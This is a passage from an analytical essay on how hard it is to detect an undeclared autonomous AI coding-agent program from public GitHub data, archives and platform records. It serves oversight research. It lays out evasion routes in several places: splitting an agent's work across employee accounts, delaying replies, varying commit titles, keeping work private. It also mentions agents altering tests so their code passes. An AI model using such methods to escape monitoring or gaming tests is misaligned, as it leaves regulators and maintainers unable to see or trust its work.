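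It is unclear what r would be for real commits. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, calculated r for 112 characteristics of patients in Vermont and nearby. The median was only 0.02, but r reached 0.29 for whether patients had received a certain blood test on time, which depends heavily on a clinic's routine. The length of a commit message probably depends at least as much on its author's routine. Horikawa and colleagues have released the identifiers of all their commits and the detectors' predictions, so anyone could group the commits by author and measure r directly.

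The figure of 7.9 is also too high for an undeclared agent, because it comes from agents in the training data. When Claude Code was absent from that data, a flag from the word detector multiplied the odds by only about 1.5. Even 30 independent flags would add little, because the commits without a flag would cancel nearly all of the gain. The detector flagged only 2.4% of Claude Code's commits, so 30 flags would take about 1,250 commits, and a typical person would collect about 20 flags over the same number.

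### Several accounts and one operator

An operator can spread an agent's work over several accounts, so an investigator might want to pool those as well, but would first need to know which accounts belong together. Mockus (2026), in *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code*, attempted this for 5.87 billion commits from the archive that also supplied the large count of agent commits. The commits contain 106.8 million different combinations of author name and email address, which Mockus reduced to 62.7 million identities.

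Measured against pairs of names that people had judged by hand, the map had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.70. About one in eight of the pairs it joined therefore belonged to different people, and it failed to join three in ten of the pairs that belonged together. An earlier map of the same archive had a precision of 0.52, or 0.95 without a single group in which it had merged more than three million names as if they were one person.

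If one author name shares an email address with a second, and the second shares a username with a third, a program that follows every link will merge all three. A placeholder address such as "root@localhost" can join thousands of strangers this way. *Scaling Author Identity Disambiguation to the World of Code* (Mockus, 2026) measured these errors using 2.64 million links between names whose GitHub account numbers were known. Overall, 11.4% of the links were false. The rate was 5.7% for names with fewer than 10 links and 99.8% for names with 100 to 499.

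Even at the lower rate of 5.7% false links, a chain of ten links would contain at least one false link about 44% of the time if errors were independent. An investigator who pooled flags across such a chain could blame one person for another's commits.

Most of these links depend on names and email addresses, which an operator can choose freely. An earlier system, *ALFAA* (2019), also compared the wording of commit messages to help link commits with an empty or generic author name. Mockus's newer classifier matched its accuracy without using the wording, which suggests that style adds little when names and addresses are real. Style might add more when they are false, but these tests hardly measured that because most of the people in them weren't trying to hide. Mockus also deliberately avoids linking the identities of people who have masked their email addresses for privacy. This protects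 people with good reasons for anonymity, but it would equally protect an operator who used the same masks.

### Agent or human, but not whose agent

Suppose pooling had none of these difficulties and showed without error which accounts agents were running. If accounts were distributed like the commits in the example, agents would run 5,900 of every 100,000, and one of those would belong to the program. The odds of 2.5 to 1 after six flags assumed that every other account belonged to a person. Once ordinary agents are included, an account with six flags has at best about a one in 5,900 chance of belonging to the program.

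More commits would not improve on that, because a flag is evidence that some agent did the work, not which one, and other agents' commits are flagged too. If the program's commits resembled those of the known agents less than the known agents' commits resemble each other, its accounts would even rank below theirs.

Classifiers can identify the model that wrote a piece of code under favorable conditions, but that may not be enough to find an undeclared agent program. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), the best classifier named the right model for up to 95.4% of complete C programs when it had to choose among five models. It would have attributed a program by any other model to one of those five. Even the correct model name would not identify the operator if many organizations can use the model.

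### A rise in the total

An investigator could also estimate the total share of agent-written code instead of trying to identify individual commits. If that share rose by more than the known products could explain, undeclared agents might account for the excess. Daniotti and colleagues estimated national shares of AI-written code by correcting the number of flags for the classifier's errors.

The standard correction comes from epidemiology, where researchers use imperfect tests to estimate how many people have a disease. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give it as

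true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Sensitivity* is another name for recall. *Specificity* is the share of human commits that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, which is one minus the false-positive rate. The formula follows from the fact that all flags fall either on agent commits, at the rate given by the sensitivity, or on human commits, at the false-positive rate. In the example, the detector flags 8.83% of commits and its specificity is 93.73%, so

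(0.0883 + 0.9373 − 1) ÷ (0.497 + 0.9373 − 1) = 0.0256 ÷ 0.4343 ≈ 0.059,

which is the share the example started with.

If the investigator believes that the false-positive rate is 7.3% when it is really 6.3%, the estimated share falls from 5.9% to 3.7%. That is a difference of about 2,200 commits in every 100,000, while the program writes only one in every 100,000. To keep the error smaller than the program's own contribution, the investigator would have to know the false-positive rate to within about one commit in 200,000. Measuring it that precisely would take nearly three billion commits known to be human, written under the same conditions as the ones under investigation.

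The medical example in Edwards's paper shows how uncertain a corrected estimate can be when a test's error rate is measured on few cases. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty arose because the researchers had to take the test's specificity from a study with only 32 uninfected people.

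Edwards and colleagues stress that the error rates must also carry over from the test cases to the new sample, and for commits they may not. On the same commits from August 2026, the feature detector's false-positive rate was about 1.9% when its training data ended in June 2025, and about 4.9% when the data ran through July 2026. These rates follow from the precision and recall that Horikawa and colleagues report for Claude Code. If someone retrained the detector but kept the old error rates in the formula, they would estimate that Claude Code wrote about 80% of the commits, although it had signed only 11%. A careful investigator would measure the rates again after retraining, but a change in how people write can alter the rates even if the detector stays the same.

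If the detector flags a smaller share of commits than its assumed false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative estimate for the share of agent work, so at least one of the assumed rates must be wrong. Smaller errors in those rates are harder to notice because the estimate is still plausible.

Sampling error would be a problem even if the detector's error rates were known exactly. For the program's share of commits to be twice the standard error of the estimate, the sample would need about 17 billion commits, more than GitHub would receive in a year at its April 2026 rate.

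The rise would also have to be one that known agents don't explain. In Horikawa's monthly tests, Claude Code's signed share grew by an average of 0.8 percentage points a month, which is 800 times the program's whole output. An investigator can subtract the commits that known agents have signed, but their unsigned work is growing too, and nobody knows by how much. A small program would be too small to notice in the total, and a large unexplained rise would more likely come from people who had turned off the line that credits their agent.

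### What a narrower search changes

The calculation changes greatly if the investigator already knows something about the program. Suppose that the program writes 1,000 of the 100 million public commits made over ten months. The investigator learns from one tip that it belongs to one of 20 organizations, which together publish 50,000 commits over the ten months, and from another that it ran for only one of those months. Finally, the investigator learns of a trait, perhaps an odd way of naming test files, that appears in half of the program's commits and in 1% of everyone else's.

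| What the investigator searches | Commits | From the program | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public commits | 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The 20 organizations | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| The 20 organizations in the right month | 5,900 | 1,000 | about 1 in 6 |
| Commits from that month with the trait | about 550 | 500 | about 9 in 10 |

Without the tips, the same trait would be almost useless. About a million of the 100 million commits would have it, and only one in 2,000 of those would be the program's. This search used no detector, and each tip increased the program's share of the remaining commits by more than the word detector's flags, which increased it only about sixfold.

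A narrow window also makes a rise in the total easier to see. If ordinary agents write 5.9% of the organizations' other commits, agents' share of all their commits would rise to about 22% in the month when the program ran. That increase of about 16 points is far larger than the 2.2 points that a moderate error in the false-positive rate would cause. The months without the program would also help, because they show how often the detector flags these organizations' usual work. But the increase would look the same if one of the organizations had bought Claude Code licenses that month.

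The jump might not appear at all if the agent were unlike those in the training data. If the word detector performed as it did on Claude Code without training on it, the program's 1,000 commits would produce about eight more flags than 1,000 human commits. The detector would raise roughly 100 flags on that month's commits anyway, and that number would vary by about ten through chance alone.

A very distinctive trait can identify an agent even without a list of suspects. Khosravani and Mockus searched for fixed addresses and phrases of this kind, but an undeclared agent has no published examples to take them from. A trait that doesn't depend on the text might work instead, such as the number of unrelated projects an author contributes to. Mockus found 22,877 author identities that had each contributed to at least 100 unrelated projects. Only 3% were already on his lists of bots and unusable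 names, and the rest included Cursor's agent. A similar search could find an unlisted agent that worked on many strangers' projects, but it would miss one that worked only on its own company's code.

A classifier that chooses from a list of suspects can be right only if the true author is on the list. Dauber and colleagues tested this with ten suspects and five other programmers whose code was not in the training data, and deliberately drew most of the test samples from those five outsiders. Given seven code fragments at a time, the classifier identified the right suspect in 98% of cases where the author was on the list. When the outsiders were included, it could give no answer if its confidence was low. At the confidence threshold that best balanced precision and recall, 39% of the answers it did give were wrong. An investigator with a list of 20 suspected organizations would face the same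 risk if the program belonged to an organization not on the list.

Once an account is under suspicion, its other writing may help identify the person behind it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had language models summarize what people revealed about themselves in posts on the forum Hacker News, then match the summaries to LinkedIn profiles. The models could decline to answer. At 90% precision, they found 68% of the matches with 1,000 candidate accounts, and this fell only to 55% with 89,000.

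In that test every LinkedIn profile had a match among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues also tested Reddit accounts that they had split in two, and estimated that their method would still find about 9% of matches at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. Such precision could be possible even when matches are this rare if a few people reveal so much that almost nobody else could be mistaken for them.

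The evidence for that estimate is thin. With matches so rare, 90% precision requires the method to wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the accounts that have no match, but the researchers tested only 5,000 such accounts. Even with no errors in 5,000, the true error rate could be as high as one in 1,700, which would put precision below 2%.

The method also depends on people writing about their jobs, schools and interests. Lermen and colleagues note that it relies more on what people say than on how they say it. An agent that submits only code and short commit messages would give it very little to match.

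## What an undeclared agent program would leave on code platforms

Even if a tip narrows a search to one organization and one month, the search will fail if the program left nothing in public. A company typically builds an agent in private, has its own staff use it, tries it on other people's projects and then releases it. The release leaves by far the most traces, and an undeclared program would never reach that stage.

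### Private development and internal use

During development, an agent's code, test runs and commits can all stay on the company's own machines or in private repositories, which outsiders cannot search.

Most agent work on GitHub already seems to be private. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text written to steer AI agents, collected all of the roughly 95 million issues and pull requests that GitHub users opened publicly in the four months to September 30, 2026. By GitHub's count, agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September alone. At least 15 million of those must have been private, even if every public item was an agent's pull request from September. If the public items were spread evenly over the four months, more than three quarters of the agents' September pull requests were private. The two counts may define a pull request slightly differently,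 but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

GitHub's staff used Copilot's coding agent on their own work before its launch. In *GitHub Copilot Coding Agent*, a Hacker News discussion from around the launch, the agent ranks fifth among contributors to its own repository. A GitHub employee confirms there that people hold the first four places, and another commenter wonders whether pressure from management inflated the count of 1,000 pull requests made with the agent. Outsiders learned about this work because GitHub's employees talked about it.

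Some companies develop in the open, so their own use of agents is visible. Khosravani and Mockus found 1,799 commits by an agent called Roo Code, all in one project, presumably Roo Code's own. They also examined four established projects that had adopted OpenHands, one of which belongs to the organization that makes it. Together the four projects made 151 commits in the six months before adoption and 752 in the five months after. An observer could notice such a jump without knowing the agent's name. But in two of the projects, nearly all the later commits fell in the first month, as they might if a team were rushing to meet a deadline. Khosravani and Mockus already knew that an agent had worked on these projects, and they don't report how many projects without an agent had similar jumps.

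Private work can also become public later. Willison's *GitHub Public repo history tool* uses records of when an owner makes a private repository public. The repository's commits then appear with their original dates, so an agent's early work could be discovered years later. A company that wanted to hide this work could keep the repository private, or combine all its commits into one before publishing it.

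### Trials on other people's projects

A company learns more about its agent by trying it on unfamiliar code, and outside maintainers will judge the results for free. A secret program would be most likely to leave public traces during these trials. The traces could include new accounts, repeated phrases in messages, unfamiliar configuration files or clusters of similar pull requests.

An observer who counts configuration files by name can notice a new name spreading without knowing what the files are for. Khosravani and Mockus found no files named "CLAUDE.md" or "GEMINI.md" in their December 2024 snapshot. By April 2026 they counted 151,390 occurrences of "CLAUDE.md" and 19,453 of "GEMINI.md". However, these files mostly come from customers who set up a released product in their own projects. An agent on trial sends changes to someone else's project, and its operator can keep its instructions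 in a private copy of that project.

Repeated phrases are more promising. Nearly all of Copilot's pull requests open with a commit titled "Initial plan", so someone who listed the most common commit titles from new accounts could have found that cluster without having heard of Copilot. But the phrase itself is unremarkable, and an operator could avoid such a pattern by having the agent vary its titles.

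An agent with its own account may also have its pull requests held up because it has not signed a *contributor license agreement* (CLA). Many projects require contributors to sign one, which gives the project the right to use their code. *CLA Bot and AI Agents?*, a discussion on Python's developer forum, describes a fix that a developer prepared with Copilot in March 2026. An automatic check held up the pull request because the commits' author was Copilot's bot account, which had not signed the agreement. The developer had hesitated to delete Copilot's name because that did not seem transparent, but rewrote the commits after some discussion. Another participant called this the right solution for now.

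In this case, an honest contributor removed an agent's signature because of a rule about copyright. The code editor project Zed had solved the same problem by exempting Copilot's account from its check. An unknown agent would get no exemption, and a maintainer might well ask who was behind the account. A company that wanted to avoid the question would probably have its employees submit the agent's work under their own names, so there would be no new account to find.

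### Copilot and Jules before their release

Agents that are now well known offer a rough test of whether public data could have revealed a program before its maker did. Khosravani and Mockus give the month of the earliest commit they found for each agent, and most of the other dates come from the companies' posts.

| Event | Copilot's coding agent | Google's Jules |
|---|---|---|
| First public announcement | By February 7, 2025 | December 11, 2024 |
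| Creation of the bot account | February 12, 2025 | Not known |
| Earliest commit in World of Code | November 2024 | February 2025 |
| Opening to the public | May 19, 2025 | May 20, 2025 |

The earliest public commits attributed to Jules date from at least seven weeks after Google announced it. Google's staff were already using the agent when *The next chapter of the Gemini era for developers* (Basu Mallick and Korevec, 2024) introduced it, and a group of trusted testers got access that day. The testers may have worked on private projects, maintainers may have squashed the agent's commits, or Jules may have used a different author name at first. *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent* (Korevec, 2025) announced that Google was opening the agent to everyone. Anyone looking for its commits could have found some by then, but the agent had already been public knowledge for five months.

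Copilot looks like the opposite case, because its earliest commit seems to date from November, about three months before GitHub announced the agent. GitHub first presented it under the code name Project Padawan, in a post whose Japanese version is dated February 7 (GitHub, 2025). If the November date is right, an outsider could in principle have found the agent's work while the project was still secret.

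The November 2024 date is probably wrong. Evers (2025) records in *collab*, part of Zed's source code, that GitHub created the agent's bot account on February 12, 2025, with the number 198982749. That number is in the email address on the Copilot commit in the Python discussion, so nobody could have made a commit with that address before the account existed.

Such a date could have an innocent explanation. A computer's clock may have been wrong, or a developer may have reworked an older commit and kept its original date. One misdated commit among the agent's more than one million would be enough to set the earliest month. The date could also be genuine if GitHub tested the agent under an earlier identity that the search happened to match.

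Upload records could help settle this, because they show when a commit reached GitHub, regardless of the date on the commit. *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (2026) uses them to check whether the World of Code archive never collected a missing commit or the project later removed it from its history.

Khosravani and Mockus write that neither agent appeared in their December 2024 snapshot, which would fit a false date. But the only 2025 agents they list searching for in that snapshot are Claude Code, Cursor's agent, Codex and Gemini CLI, so they may not have searched for the two missing agents.

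Both bot accounts also had revealing names, "google-labs-jules" and "copilot-swe-agent" ("SWE" stands for software engineering). Without the names, an observer could still have found the agents after release by looking for authors active in many unrelated projects. By November 2025, Jules had committed to 16,924 projects and Copilot's agent to 85,739. Google's *Jules, our asynchronous coding agent, is now available for everyone* reports that users publicly shared more than 140,000 code improvements during the beta.

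The trials before release would have been much harder to notice. When either agent was missing from the training data, the detectors that Horikawa and colleagues tested flagged mostly commits written by humans, and an observer in early 2025 would have had fewer known agents to train on. So there is no good evidence that an outsider could have discovered either program before its maker announced it. Google and GitHub were preparing to advertise these agents, so they had little reason to disguise them. A company with a secret program would presumably take more care, although a trial lasting years would keep leaving traces.

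### Public archives and their gaps

An investigator who gets a tip will often need records from months earlier. GH Archive has stored GitHub's public timeline in hourly files since February 2011. Since 2015 it has taken the data from GitHub's Events API, a feed of public activity. World of Code and Software Heritage instead copy the code and its history.

The feed has become less useful for this kind of work. It used to cover the past 90 days, but GitHub planned to cut this to 30 from January 30, 2025, according to its *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API* (2024). In October 2025 it also removed the commit summaries from upload records and many details from pull request records. GitHub (2025) described this as "no loss of data", because anyone can look up the missing details through another interface. But if an operator rewrites a description or deletes a repository before anyone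 looks it up, the archive will no longer have a copy of the original.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* found that in August 2026 GH Archive held only about 2% as many issues as the researchers' own crawl, and that it has had no pull request descriptions since October 9, 2025. The researchers still trust the archive for estimating rates, since the share of issues with hidden text was similar in both sources. But a sample that is good enough for estimating rates can easily miss a single program. If the archive kept a random 2% of issues, there would be a 36% chance that it held none from a program that had posted 50, and an 82% chance for a program that had posted ten.

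An investigator can avoid this gap by crawling GitHub directly, as those researchers did, but a crawl misses anything that has since been deleted. In the Python case, a forum participant could still read the original commits with Copilot's name on them after the developer had replaced them. GitHub eventually removes such replaced commits, so an observer has to look before then.

World of Code also has gaps. It is missing some of the newest commits, and Khosravani and Mockus put the missing share at 15–46% for part of the period they studied. It also collects only from sites on its list. Khosravani and Mockus identified 1,500 code-hosting sites that the archive had not covered, and added 61,298 repository addresses from them. A company that ran its agent on an unlisted site would leave nothing in either archive, even if the site was public.

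The most revealing public records disappear quickly. Some projects run agents through GitHub's automation service, which keeps a log of each run. The log can show how an agent worked, not just the result recorded in a commit. GitHub deletes the public logs after at most 90 days, and the basic record of each run after 400 days. *GH-AWTrace* (2026) tried to save the logs of 2.45 million runs from the 90 days before its cutoff but got files for only 561,367 (23%). Many of the downloaded archives were empty, and the researchers could not always tell why.

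### Records held by the platform and the developer

GitHub presumably keeps unpublished records of logins, network addresses and the access tokens that programs use in place of a password. These records could link several accounts to one office or machine more reliably than public names and email addresses can. They would be the best evidence of who runs an agent, short of the operator's own records, though an operator could make the link harder to find by using separate devices and networks.

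How much a code platform can record about an agent depends on where the agent runs. Copilot's coding agent runs on machines that GitHub's automation service provides. At launch, GitHub described session logs that show the agent's reasoning and the checks it performed, and each commit now links to its session log. If a company runs its own agent in its own data center, GitHub receives only the finished commits and the requests that deliver them. It would see which account and token sent the work, but not which model wrote it or what instructions the model had.

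Outsiders can now more easily identify who was responsible for some declared agents' contributions. Since June 2026, a search for a person's pull requests on GitHub's website has also returned those that Copilot opened at the person's direction, according to GitHub's *Copilot authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026). Researchers who rely on this search may now mistakenly count Copilot's pull requests as the person's own.

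The developer's own logs can provide the most information. They may include the instructions a person gave, the model that received them, each command the agent ran, and any approvals or corrections a person made. But if the program is undeclared, the developer also has the strongest reason to withhold or alter them.

| Records | Did an AI write it? | Which agent? | Who operates it? | Did the agent act alone? |
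|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pages and archives | Yes, if signed; otherwise an uncertain estimate | Only if it is declared | Usually just an account name | Sometimes a hint from timing |
| The platform's private records | Yes, if the agent runs on the platform | Yes, if it runs on the platform | Often, from logins and tokens | Partly, if it runs on the platform |
| The developer's own logs | Yes, if complete | Yes, if complete | Yes, if complete | Usually, if complete |

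An inspector who gets access to a company's logs could still check them against public records. GitHub records the time of a pull request or comment independently of the sender. If an account posted 40 replies in one night and the logs show no agent session and no employee at work, the logs are incomplete. A company could fabricate entries to match, but it would have to do so for every public event and avoid contradicting GitHub's data.

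### The same change from a tool and from an agent

No detector can prove beyond doubt that an AI wrote a particular commit. Even such proof wouldn't show a breach of a rule that allows AI tools but not autonomous agents.

Suppose a calendar program shows the wrong weekday. At one company, an engineer notices the fault, asks a permitted coding tool for a repair, reads the two changed lines and submits them. At another, an agent finds the fault by itself, writes the same repair, tests it and submits it through an engineer's account. Once merged, both commits can have the same lines, the same kind of message and an employee's name as author. They differ only in who noticed the fault, who decided to fix it and whether anyone read the result, and Git doesn't record any of these.

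In terms of odds,

odds of autonomy afterward = odds before × (chance of this commit if an agent acted alone ÷ chance of this commit if a person directed a tool).

If the two chances are equal, the fraction is 1 and the commit doesn't change the odds. Collecting more commits of this kind doesn't help, because each one also multiplies the odds by 1. A better detector would reduce false alarms, but even a perfect one would leave this question open, because both commits really are AI-written.

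In practice the fraction is unlikely to be exactly 1, because an unsupervised agent may choose tasks that nobody needs done, or change a project's tests so that its code passes. But a careless person with a permitted tool may submit the same things, and apparently nobody has measured how much more often an unsupervised agent does so. Without that measurement, an investigator has no basis for choosing any particular value.

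Even signed commits don't show how much a person contributed. Khosravani and Mockus checked 146 commits that their search had correctly matched by message. They judged that an agent had written 139 and that people had written the other seven with some help. They still recommend calling such commits "agent-touched" rather than fully autonomous. An agent can write every line of a commit while a person decides what it should do and checks the result.

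Horikawa and colleagues recommend that makers of coding agents record authorship in signed commit data that survives editing and squashing. This would help maintainers who need to know which agent wrote a change. But a regulator could not use it to determine whether the agent had acted alone, and the operator of a secret agent could leave the record out.

The distinction is becoming harder to draw because ordinary products now work without supervision. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* describes a feature that automatically starts the agent at set times or in response to repository events. The agent can then attempt a fix and open a draft pull request. GitHub offered this in private repositories first and said public ones would follow.

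Jules can do something similar after opening a pull request. Since February, it has been able to read the error when an automatic check fails, write a fix and resubmit the code by itself, according to Releasebot's *Jules Release Notes* (2026). The same update lets users choose whether commits name Jules, the user or both. A customer of a well-known product can therefore produce unattended work under only their own name, without hiding anything from a regulator.

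Whether an agent's work on a code platform breaks a rule depends on how the rule defines a tool. Aguirre's proposal, for example, would not block a system for its autonomy alone. A scheduled agent that fixes failing tests is autonomous in a narrow sense, but its commits reveal little about how general or intelligent the underlying system is.

### Pace, breadth and replies as evidence of autonomy

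An account's behavior over days or weeks can reveal much more about supervision than a single commit can. If an account sends 60 pull requests a day and a careful reader needs ten minutes for each, checking them all would take ten hours. Nobody keeps that up for long while also answering comments. Shambaugh found 59 hours of regular activity on MJ Rathbun's account, which is stronger evidence because it includes three nights.

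This evidence, like the bursts of pull requests at DataFusion, remains even if every signature is removed. Sustained activity of this kind makes it likely that software was working without close supervision.

Software that isn't an AI agent has worked unsupervised on GitHub for years. Dependabot, a bot that updates the outside components a project uses, had made 475,379 commits in 44,731 projects by November 2025, according to Khosravani and Mockus. It works fast, at all hours and across unrelated projects, so a search based on pace and breadth alone would place it among the leading suspects.

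Khosravani and Mockus note that older bots keep to predictable schedules, change few kinds of files and reuse the same messages, while AI agents write diverse code that suits each project. An account that works around the clock, repairs unrelated programs and gives sensible answers to reviewers is therefore probably running an AI agent with little supervision. That agent may still be a product anyone can buy. To show that it was undeclared, an investigator would have to rule out the commercial products, and ruling out those that leave no signature would require records from their makers or from the operator.

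The timing of replies has similar limits. An answer that arrives 20 seconds after a detailed review comment was probably not typed by a person, but a person may have pasted the comment into a chatbot. Stenberg described reporters who did this with his questions about curl. A long series of instant replies at all hours would be better evidence of an agent, because a person relaying messages would have to sleep.

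An organization that expected this kind of scrutiny could easily defeat it by delaying the agent's replies and spreading its work over several accounts. Split among 20 employees' accounts, 60 pull requests a day would come to three each, a busy but believable rate for a programmer. The delays would somewhat slow the agent's work on outside projects, but its work on the organization's private code would need no delays because outsiders can't see the timing there.

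A frantic pace can show that nobody was checking an account's work, but unchecked accounts can also work at a normal pace. Searching for frantic accounts would mostly expose hobbyists, careless companies and customers of ordinary products who leave their agents running overnight.
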